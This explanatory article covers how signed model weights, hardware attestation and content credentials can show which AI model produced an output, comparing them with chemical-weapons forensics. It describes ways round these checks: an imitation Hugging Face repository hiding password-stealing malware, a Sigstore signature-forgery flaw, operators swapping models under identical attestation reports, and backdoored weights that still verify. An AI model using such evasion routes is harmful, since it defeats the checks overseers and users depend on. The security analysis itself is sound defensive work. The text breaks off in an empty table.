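# Cryptographic evidence of which AI model was used: signed weights, attested inference and content credentials

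## Physical samples, digital records and what it means to identify a model

Cryptographic evidence of AI model use consists of digital records that let an outsider check which AI model produced a given text, image or piece of software. A model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers called weights. Training produces these weights, which make one model behave differently from another. Developers can sign the weight files they release. Server hardware can report which files and programs it has loaded, a procedure called attestation. Software can attach signed records of origin, called Content Credentials, to the media it generates. Unlike most physical evidence, each of these requires someone to set it up before the output exists. In chemical weapons investigations, for example, chemists have recovered proof of an attack years later with no help from the attacker.

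### Residues in the craters at Birjinni

On August 25, 1988, according to eyewitnesses, Iraqi warplanes dropped three clusters of four bombs on Birjinni, a small Kurdish village in the mountains of northern Iraq. On June 10, 1992, a forensic team from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch took soil and metal fragments from four of the craters. Chemists at Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, began analyzing them in February 1993. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) announced that six samples held mustard gas or its breakdown products, and the other six held two acids that form when the nerve agent sarin reacts with water. The residues had been in the ground for three years and nine months when the team collected them.

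The chemistry of such a residue narrows down its possible sources. *Analysis of Polar Nerve Agent Hydrolysis Products* (Riches, 2013) explains that the acids nerve agents leave behind are stable and have no common natural sources. Human Rights Watch called one of them, isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, a unique fingerprint of sarin. This is slightly too strong, because *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* (John, van der Schans et al., 2017) points out that chlorosarin and a variant of the nerve agent VX would leave the same acid. All three chemicals are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled list, so the ambiguity hardly matters in deciding whether someone used a banned weapon.

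Residues can also point to a production method. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018), written by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the convention, describes breakdown products as a kind of "memory" of the original chemical. By-products and unreacted ingredients may survive alongside them. The OPCW (2020) used such traces to investigate a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found that the sarin's chemical profile correlated strongly with the one expected from the ingredients and production route of Syria's program.

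An investigator can also divide a physical sample. Under the procedure in OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors split each sample into eight portions. They use two on site, keep five for outside laboratories and give one to the inspected state, which can then run its own test. When samples are sent out, two laboratories in different countries work without knowledge of each other, and the OPCW accepts a detection only if both report it. John and colleagues describe one such case, in which laboratories in Munich and Rijswijk separately found markers of sarin in the tissues of a woman who had died in Syria in April 2013.

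All of this depends on knowing that the material in the laboratory came from the site. A sample's chain of custody is the record of who held it, when, and in what packaging. For Birjinni it runs from the archaeologist who bagged the soil, through a colleague's luggage and several courier shipments, to a locked refrigerator at Porton Down. A weak chain can make an object useless as evidence. At Ltamenah the OPCW's investigators set aside a corroded metal sheet because they were unsure of its origin and could not fully confirm its custody. They relied on another fragment, whose path over eleven months they had reconstructed from geolocated video, documents and interviews.

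Chemical residues can survive without anyone arranging to preserve them, but they don't always. Ala'Aldeen (2005), in *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents*, reports on ten soil samples collected in August and September 1992 from other Kurdish areas attacked with chemical weapons. The same British laboratory found no trace of any agent in them, probably because rain had broken down the chemicals and washed the products away. Even at Birjinni, samples from two victims' graves contained no trace. The forensic team had started with low expectations, and Human Rights Watch's *The Chemical Weapons Attack on Birjinni* notes that a lack of physical evidence "would indicate little".

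### What AI output lacks

A paragraph from a language model is a string of characters, and nothing in the string has to record where it came from. It contains no leftover ingredients and does not decay into products that could reveal its source. Copies are perfect, so no examination can distinguish the original from a duplicate. Anyone can retype the text, which preserves the words but loses any data about their origin that the first file may have carried. Every laboratory can have the whole sample, but they would all be studying the same characters, so a second laboratory adds little if those characters are not enough to identify the model.

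Language models differ in the style of their output, and researchers use these differences to identify them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reviews this work. One method, LLMmap, distinguishes 42 versions of language models with more than 95 percent accuracy from their answers to eight carefully chosen questions. But the method requires access to a live system, so it can't help an investigator who has only a suspicious letter. The result is also a probability, and a company that knows the test questions can tune its system to pass. A developer could instead build in a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself, but the trace would then no longer be natural.

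It is also hard to say what would count as an answer to "which model?" Most people use hosted models, through a service run by the developer or another company. The service's product name covers the weights, the standing instructions that the operator adds to each conversation, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Companies change these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had been talking to. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear exactly which version produced the images and which one replaced it.

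They also tested whether each model name refers to a single configuration. OpenAI's programming interface has returned a short code, the system fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the name with 37 was a dated version that developers treat as fixed. No single code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a name's answers. A new code does not necessarily indicate a different model, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, but it does prevent an outsider from using the code to establish that the model is the same.

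They formalize the problem by treating a name as an input to a mapping, *r*, whose output is a system configuration. The name *i* is stable over some context (a period, a country, a group of users) if *r*(*i*) is the same configuration for every observation in that context. A safety finding about an unstable name may be true of the system tested, but later readers cannot work out which system that was. Model identity therefore means the exact weights and the exact configuration in which they ran, neither of which a product name determines.

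### Fixing a file, a signer and a date

A hash is the basic tool for identifying a file. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is one word or hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the five letters "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e. Changing the first byte so that the file reads "Hello" produces a hash that begins 185f8db32271fe25. The files differ in one bit out of 40, but the hash digits shown here match in only two positions, by chance. Anyone who recorded the first hash can detect the change without having kept the original file.

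There are more possible files than hashes, so two files can in principle have the same hash. Finding a second file to match a given SHA-256 hash would take around 2^256 attempts by brute force. Finding any two files that match each other would take around 2^128, which is much easier but still far out of reach. The difference matters when the author of a file is a suspect, because a dishonest author could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, then publish that hash. Researchers have been able to build such pairs for MD5, an older hash function, since 2004. A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so saving the same weights in a different file format changes it completely, even if the model gives identical answers.

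Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not show who vouches for a file. That requires a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for given data and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, the signer chooses two secret prime numbers and publishes their product *n* together with a number *e*. The signer uses the primes to compute a secret number *d*. To sign a hash *h*, the signer computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where "mod *n*" is the remainder after division by *n*. To verify the signature, anyone can compute *s*^*e* mod *n* and check that the result equals *h*.

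With the toy primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, *e* can be 3, and *d* is then 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If someone swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the swap. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and recover *d*, but nobody has publicly shown how to do this when the primes have about 300 digits each.

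A public key is only a number, so a verifier needs a reason to believe that it belongs to a particular company. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a named party holds a given key. A higher issuer may certify the issuer's own key, and so on up to a root key that the verifier's software already trusts. Web browsers check this certificate chain each time a user opens a bank's site. The chain depends on every issuer having checked names properly and kept its private key private. 字母榜's *AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and cryptography, explains that someone who recovered an issuer's private key could sign a valid certificate for a fake bank.

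AI has recently made that worry more concrete. The same article describes a Google DeepMind experiment from November 2026 in which two AI agents repeated a calculation that earlier cryptographers had used to forge signatures with old 1,024-bit RSA keys. The agents cut the computing time from 1,380 processor-years to 391. The result does not threaten keys in common use today, which are at least twice as long. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though the attack affects no system in production. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by November 30 Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. A few days later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*,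 quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency had urged immediate upgrades. Government agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

Evidence is more vulnerable to such a break than an ordinary web connection, because a court or an inspector may need it many years later. A forger who recovers a private key can sign new files and backdate them. A trusted timestamp guards against this. The signer sends the hash of a file to an independent service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. This shows that the file existed by that time, though it may be much older. If the timestamp covers a signature, that signature remains usable as evidence after its own scheme is broken, as long as the scheme the service used is still secure.

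The timestamping service could lie too, or lose its key. A transparency log reduces the need to trust any single party by keeping a public record in which later deletions or changes can be detected. Most logs do this with a tree of hashes. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two values together gives the root, which the operator signs and publishes. Altering any entry changes the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, which anyone can use with the hash of C to recompute the root. For a log of a million entries, about twenty hashes are enough. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

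Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that outsiders can detect alteration if they check for it, but cannot prevent it. An operator could show one version to an inspector and a different one to everybody else, and they would discover this only by comparing roots. Recording an entry in the log also does not verify that the entry is true.

These tools replace part of a chain of custody. The labeled bags from Birjinni mattered because nobody can tell by inspection whether someone has switched one bag of soil for another. If investigators record a file's hash in a public log on the day they collect it, hashing the file again will reveal any later switch, however carelessly people handled the file. The hash can't reveal changes made before it was recorded. If an operator edited a server's records in the morning and investigators hashed them in the afternoon, the hash would match the edited version.

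### Four claims that people run together

Suppose a forged government letter appears online and officials announce that a certain model wrote it for a certain state. That single announcement contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Mechanism that addresses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This file is the released model | The developer's signature over the hashes of the weight files | Whether anyone ran the file |
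| This server loaded that file | An attestation report, in which a processor's hardware signs a statement of what the machine loaded | Which outputs the server produced |
| This output came from that server | A signed receipt tying one input and one output to the attested model | Who sent the input, and why |
| This person or state asked for it | None by itself | Investigators need account records, payments, network data and witnesses |

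The inference fails if evidence is missing for any row. A correctly signed file may be on thousands of disks whose owners never run it. An attestation report may show that a server loaded weights with a particular hash, but if no developer has published that hash, a verifier cannot tell from the report which model the server loaded. Proof that a server loaded the right model on Monday does not show that the model wrote a letter on Tuesday unless some record connects the two, since the operator may have written the letter on another machine or by hand. Content Credentials on an image or document fall under the claim about where an output came from, but they usually rely on the signer's statement that its product made the item, without any hardware report on what was running.

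No signature can identify the person who made a request. Even if every user signed every prompt, the signature would show only which key approved it, and a thief or a colleague can use someone else's key. Someone might also request an incriminating output so that it would be traced to a rival. Chemical evidence has the same limit. At Ltamenah, chemical analysis linked the sarin to a production program. To conclude that a Syrian Su-22 had dropped it, the OPCW also needed flight data, witnesses, satellite images and the shape of a bomb fragment. It also considered whether someone had staged the attack, and it said that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" its conclusion.

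### Evidence that someone has to choose to make

Identifying a chemical weapon differs from identifying a model in whose cooperation the investigator needs. Iraq's government denied the 1988 attacks, and its forces kept the inhabitants away from the countryside for years. Villagers who returned to Birjinni in 1991 found their houses razed and landmines around the ruins, but the residue was still in the craters. Syria did not take up the OPCW's invitations to present its views or describe its own inquiries, and the laboratories identified the sarin without its help.

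Attestation lacks this independence. Ristea and Mavroudis rate it as stronger than testing a system's behavior from outside, which can miss a deliberate, concealed change of model that attestation can expose. But attestation requires the provider's active participation, and it gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Signatures, receipts and Content Credentials have the same dependence. Engineered evidence exists only if someone chose to create it before the event, and that party may later be the suspect. A company that signs every output for its ordinary customers can skip signing for a job it wants to deny, and a state that runs downloaded weights on its own machines never has to sign anything.

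## Signed weights: proving that a file is the one its developer released

A developer that releases a model's weights soon loses track of the copies. Hubs such as Hugging Face store them, companies move them onto their own servers, and volunteers convert them to run on laptops. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, pointed out that nothing on the public hubs indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. A developer can sign the files before release so that anyone with a copy can check that it matches the original. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published in June 2025.

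### From a folder of files to one signature

A released model is a folder. The weights take up almost all of it, and large models split them across several files. The folder also holds a configuration file, which describes the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the OMS format, which covers all of these files with a single signature.

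The signing software hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. It signs the manifest with a private key. It then packages the manifest and signature with whatever a verifier will need to check them, such as a certificate. The package is called a Sigstore bundle, after the open-source signing project Sigstore. The bundle is a small separate file stored beside the model, so signing does not alter the model.

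Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the drawbacks of simpler designs. If developers signed each file separately, someone could assemble a model from genuine files that were never meant to work together. If they signed the whole folder as one block, a user who needed only part of it would still have to download and hash everything. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. With a manifest, the software can hash many files at once.

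To verify a copy, the software first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the signing library, says verification has no sensible default settings. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends deciding whether to trust the signer before checking anything else.

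### One clean copy and two altered ones

Suppose a model consists of config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds eight billion weights at 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes. The developer has signed the manifest, and a verifier receives three copies of the model. The first is unchanged. The second has a single changed byte in the weight file. The third is quantized, meaning that its weights are stored at lower precision, here about 4 bits each, which shrinks the weight file to roughly 4 gigabytes. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened from 64 digits to four.

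| File | Signed manifest | Clean copy | One altered byte | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3fa9 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| tokenizer.json | c07e | c07e | c07e | c07e |
| model.safetensors | 91d4 | 91d4 | e62b | 0a58 |
| Result | | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |

The signature on the manifest is valid in every case because nobody has changed the manifest, but the last two copies fail when the software compares hashes. The manifest can be used to identify which file differs, although a tool may not report it. When Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM model as a demonstration and then deleted its configuration file, the software reported only "Signature mismatch".

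A hash mismatch shows that two files are not identical, but not how much they differ. The altered copy has one wrong byte in 16 billion and may well answer every question as the original does. Nearly all of the quantized file is different, yet it will usually behave much like the original too. Both files produce hashes unrelated to the signed one, so counting matching digits doesn't measure how similar they are to the original. To learn more, an investigator has to obtain both sets of weights and compare the numbers in them.

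Quantized copies are a serious complication because many people run them instead of the original weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. They quantized the same weights with the same software release on two machines with different processor types. In three of the four formats they tried, the machines produced different files. The cause was a compiler setting that fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. When two possible scaling factors for a block of weights are nearly tied, the difference in rounding changes which one the software picks, and therefore the bytes it stores.

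The difference hardly affected quality. The two versions of one 4-bit model scored 10.744 and 10.750 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, and Liu and Tsai could not distinguish the gap from zero. They also found other files whose bytes differed even though they encoded the same numbers.

So honest copies can differ, and a signature on the full-precision weights does not help a user decide which quantized file to accept. The person who made the quantized file could sign it. But Liu and Tsai note that this person is usually not the original developer, and that someone who had sabotaged the weights could sign the result just as validly. To connect the quantized file to the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same hash.

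Outsiders can rarely reproduce a quantized model file from what publishers disclose. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded enough about how the software had been built for someone to repeat the conversion without guessing. The missing details are often small. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, the published information was enough to reproduce only one. After Liu and Tsai supplied the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight came out bit-for-bit identical on an ordinary PC processor. They propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of every input, including these settings.

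They also tested whether statistics could separate tampering from honest variation without an exact match. The test could miss random changes to up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, and it missed a carefully targeted edit entirely. So even a good measure of the distance between two files would not show that a small difference was harmless. Fine-tuned and merged models also fail the comparison, and CoSAI says whoever makes a new version should sign it again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that signing again at every stage becomes slow for the largest models.

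### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

OMS accepts several kinds of key. Traditionally, the developer keeps a private key for years, often with a certificate from a recognized issuer. A thief who copies this key can sign malicious models in the developer's name, possibly for a long time before anyone notices.

Sigstore lets a developer sign a model by logging in, without keeping a long-lived key. The developer signs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job identifies itself in a similar way. The software creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The software signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, and deletes the private key. By the time a user downloads the model, the certificate has expired,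 but the log entry shows that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid.

This leaves no stored key to steal, but a thief can still take over the login. An insider with access to the right account can also sign a model, and the public log only ensures that the signature leaves a trace. Somebody at the company has to look for it, which is why Red Hat's documentation tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the log's protection when it says that a rogue insider "cannot release new models" as though the company had signed them.

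A recent flaw removed the ten-minute limit. In *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, the software security company Chainguard describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could forge valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone checking a Sigstore signature as evidence should use the corrected software, because an older version might accept a forgery.

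After a signing key or account is stolen, the developer needs to withdraw trust from the thief's signatures without discarding the good ones. With a long-lived key, this is impossible if the earlier signatures lack trusted timestamps, because nobody can distinguish them from forgeries the thief has backdated. Sigstore's log dates each signature, so users can reject everything an account signed while the thief controlled it and keep the rest. CoSAI leaves this decision to each user's policy on which signers to accept. A well-run company can change its policy within minutes, but a user who never hears about the theft will keep accepting the thief's models.

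In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used software package for computer vision. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own automated release process and so carried valid signed statements of origin. Later ones, uploaded with a stolen access token, had no such statements. The signed statements did not protect people who installed the first releases, but investigators could use them to tell which route each release had taken.

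### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature supports two conclusions: the files have not changed since someone signed them, and the signer controlled a particular key or login at that time. If police find a folder on a seized computer that matches a developer's signed manifest, they can tell exactly which released files the computer's owner had, but not whether the owner ever ran them. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, likewise notes that Sigstore covers stored model files but not what a model produces.

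A signature also doesn't prove that the signer had the right files. Nesbitt (2026) makes the same point about plain hashes in *Signing is for the bad days*. The signer can be mistaken, and Google, which helped develop the signing library, says the library's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An insider might alter a model between the end of training and its release, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

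CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and a developer can sign a model that contains a hidden backdoor. A developer may also attach signed statements about the model's training data or test scores, but the signature proves only who made those statements, and so who is responsible if one is false.

The basic check may not show which of a developer's models a user has. If someone replaces the developer's latest model with an older one and includes the older model's genuine signature, the check passes because the hashes match and the signer is correct. To catch the switch, the user needs to know the hash or version that the developer published for the latest model.

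The signature covers only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers on open hubs rarely sign the entire release, so an attacker could tamper with the unsigned templates and settings that accompany signed weights.

### The imitation OpenAI release

In May 2026 the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the OMS standard, found malicious code in it on May 7 and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, but changed the instructions so that users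 would run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers put the malicious step in a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum.

The repository's counter showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer judged that the figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the script.

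Signing could have protected some of them, but only if OpenAI had signed the genuine release. A user would also have had to learn OpenAI's signing identity from OpenAI itself, require that identity in the check, and run the check before opening anything in the folder. The software would then have rejected the imitation.

Checking only that the signature was valid would not have protected a user, and might have made them feel safer. Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can sign through Sigstore, so the attackers could have signed their whole folder, including the malware, and the check would have succeeded for the identity they used. It would also have succeeded for a user who copied the expected identity from the repository's instructions, because the attackers wrote those instructions.

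Checking only the weights would not have been enough either, because an attacker can place a developer's unaltered weights next to a malicious script. A signature over the whole folder exposes the script, which is not listed in the developer's manifest.

This makes the source of the expected identity as important as the cryptography. On the *Signature verification* page of its website, IBM tells users of its Granite models to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. A hub could check the signer's identity for its users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google built with Kaggle, a hub it owns. The hub signs each model at upload with the uploader's identity, restricts who may sign for an organization, and shows whether the signature is valid. The restriction on who may sign does most to stop impostors. Without it, a "signed" label on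 the Open-OSS page would have been accurate and would have made the imitation more convincing.

### Who signs and who checks

Several companies now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and the catalog marks these models with a badge. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all of its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signed every version of Granite 4.0 it released there, although its documentation still calls the feature experimental.

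The signer is not always the company that trained the model. NVIDIA's catalog includes Meta's Llama 3.1, and users check that copy with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but users must trust NVIDIA that the files are the ones Meta released.

No one appears to have published a count of signed models for 2026, so the share of available models that carry a signature is unknown. Even a high count would not show that users were protected, because a signature protects them only if someone checks it, and checking by default remains rare. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users must check the signature themselves with a separate series of commands. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that across the industry, developers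 sign models but enforcement is still manual when servers download them. Even if an operator runs the check, an outsider has only the operator's word that the server then loaded those files.

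## Hardware attestation: proving what a server has loaded

Customers of a hosted model don't have its weight file, so a signature on that file doesn't help them. The company running the server could swap the model, and it could also rig any checking program a customer asked it to run. Hardware attestation moves the check into the processor. As the server starts, its hardware and start-up software hash what it loads, and the processor signs the hashes with a key that the operator cannot read.

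The procedure relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. In many AI systems the TEE holds a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory, so an operator who copies it gets only scrambled data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE disables debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to watch or alter a running program.

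### One connection from start to finish

IETF's *RFC 9334*, the standard architecture for remote attestation, centers on three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence against a policy. The relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents how a customer connects to Model Vault Encrypted, a service the AI company sells. When the service runs on AMD processors, the server is the attester, and the verifier is a proxy, a small program the customer runs on its own machine. The customer is the relying party, and its data isn't sent until the proxy approves the server.

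AMD builds secrets into each processor at the factory and certifies the matching public key, so anyone can trace the processor's signature back to AMD through a chain of certificates.

When the server starts, it measures its firmware, operating system kernel, settings and serving software. A measurement is a hash taken as each component loads. There can be many components, so the hardware combines their hashes in a few registers using the rule

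*new value* = *H*(*old value* ‖ *H*(*component*)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Software can add to such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A malicious program that loads late therefore can't erase the record of what loaded before it, including its own measurement. The virtual machine also creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.

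The proxy now sends the server a challenge, a fresh random number. Without it, an operator could save a good report, alter the software and keep presenting the old report. The processor answers with an attestation report, a signed statement containing the measurements and security settings. A field for server-supplied data ties the server's public key to the report. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source system of the same kind, explains that without this tie an eavesdropper could forward a genuine report, substitute its own key and read everything the customer sent.

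The proxy checks the signature against AMD's certificates and confirms that the report answers the proxy's challenge and that debugging is off. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are those expected from approved software. If every check passes, the proxy encrypts the customer's request with the server's public key, so only an attested environment can decrypt it. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the connection.

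On Intel processors, Cohere uses an Intel service, Intel Trust Authority, as the verifier. The service examines the evidence and issues a signed token, which the proxy checks. The architecture calls this the passport model and the AMD arrangement a background check. With the passport model, the customer doesn't have to interpret raw evidence, but the token may be a few minutes old and the customer has to trust the service that issued it.

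### Where the expected values come from

A measurement is useful only if someone supplies the value it should have. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for distributing these reference values, lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners among the possible suppliers. An operator that could change the values without being noticed could make any software pass the check.

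Cohere keeps its expected values in a public repository, with Sigstore signatures and entries in a transparency log. A much smaller company, sol pbc, makes a journal app that can send heavy work to a cloud server. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app's open-source release has the expected values compiled in, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly shipping a new release to everyone.

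The strictness of the check also varies. The app rejects any processor whose firmware is below a minimum level. The client in *OpenPcc* accepts processors that Intel's service has marked as out of date or in need of software hardening. Both clients would report success, so anyone relying on a past check needs to know which policy the client applied.

### Why the graphics processor needs its own evidence

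Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. The weights and the customer's text have to travel between the two, so a report on the main processor alone would not show what happened to them on the GPU.

NVIDIA's H100 and later data center GPUs have a confidential computing mode in which the GPU and the protected virtual machine agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also produces signed evidence about its firmware and settings. *OpenPcc* sends the processor's and the GPU's evidence to Intel's service, which returns a single token covering both. Cohere's proxy instead has NVIDIA's attestation service evaluate the GPU's measurements, then checks NVIDIA's signature on the result.

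The two pieces of evidence must come from the same machine. If a verifier accepted them separately, an operator could combine a report from one server with GPU evidence from another and run the model on an unprotected GPU. The encrypted session between the processor and the GPU guards against this.

It is less clear how well this works for the largest models, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At 16 bits each, one trillion weights take up two terabytes, enough to fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights and intermediate results would then cross the links between GPUs, and the paper excludes the security of those links from its scope.

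### The same report for two different models

Every step in the connection can succeed without the customer learning which model is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the protected program as a generic loader that starts without a model, fetches encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the TEE. The program can't contain the model owner's secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Because it loads the weights after starting, the same program can serve many models without changing.

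An operator could use such a loader to run an expensive model on Monday and a cheap one on Tuesday. The firmware, operating system and serving software would be identical, so the measurements would be too. Both attestation reports would be accurate and would pass verification.

The checks that existing systems describe may not identify which model weights a server has loaded. The client in *OpenPcc* checks the processor's security status, firmware hash, debugging settings and GPU state. What Cohere measures includes the firmware, kernel, serving workload, container policy and GPU driver. Neither description mentions a hash of the weights.

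The most direct fix is to include the weights in the software image that the server measures at start-up, but then every new model needs a new image, possibly hundreds of gigabytes. It is easier to write the expected hash of the weights into the serving software and have it refuse any other file. The measurement of the software then also covers the choice of model, and anyone who reads the source code can see which hash it requires. Alternatively, the software can accept any model, hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the attestation report.

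The customer then needs something to compare the hash with. For a signed open-weight model, the developer's manifest provides it. The developer of a closed model could also publish a hash, since nobody can recover the weights from it. Even a hash with no published value to match would be useful, because if it stayed the same from week to week, the customer would know that the weights had not changed. Users of GPT-4o had no such evidence when its behavior changed in April 2025.

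### How PAL\*M puts the model into the report

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds these hashes to the report. It runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an H100 attached. When the machine answers a question, PAL\*M hashes the weights, the tokenizer, the question and the answer, and ties these hashes to the report along with the challenge and the GPU's evidence. A separate protected program supplied by Intel checks that the report came from the processor and signs it.

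The system also covers what happens to a model before anyone uses it, including training, fine-tuning, testing and quantization. The machine that quantizes a model can sign a statement that a particular method turned weights with one hash into weights with another. Users can then connect the quantized copy to the original weights by checking the statement instead of repeating the conversion, but only if whoever made the copy used a machine that can produce such statements.

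Training data needs different treatment because it may not fit in protected memory. The Pile, a collection of training text, is over 800 gigabytes, while the prototype's virtual machine had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software typically leaves such data on an ordinary disk and reads the records in random order. An operator could let the system hash the whole dataset and then change a record before the software reads it.

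PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which ignores order. It converts each record *b* into a number *h*(*b*) and multiplies all the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

*MSH* = ∏ *h*(*b*)^*n*(*b*) mod *q*,

where *n*(*b*) is the number of times record *b* occurs. With a toy prime of 101 and three records that convert to 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385 and the remainder is 82, whatever the order. If someone replaces the second record with one that converts to 8, the remainder becomes 36. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which makes it impractical to find a different set of records with the same result. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an operator can't secretly supply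 one record when the software has asked for another.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use the multiset hash for data and assume that the model's weights fit in the GPU's memory. They suggest that the same method could cover weights left on disk, but they did not test this.

The abstract gives the overhead as under 11 percent for common operations, but the detailed results show slightly more than that for two such operations and far more for a single question. The paper also expresses the overhead as a share of the total running time, which gives a smaller figure than a share of the time the job would have taken without the overhead. The table uses the second method for the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both times include the time added by running under TDX.

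| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
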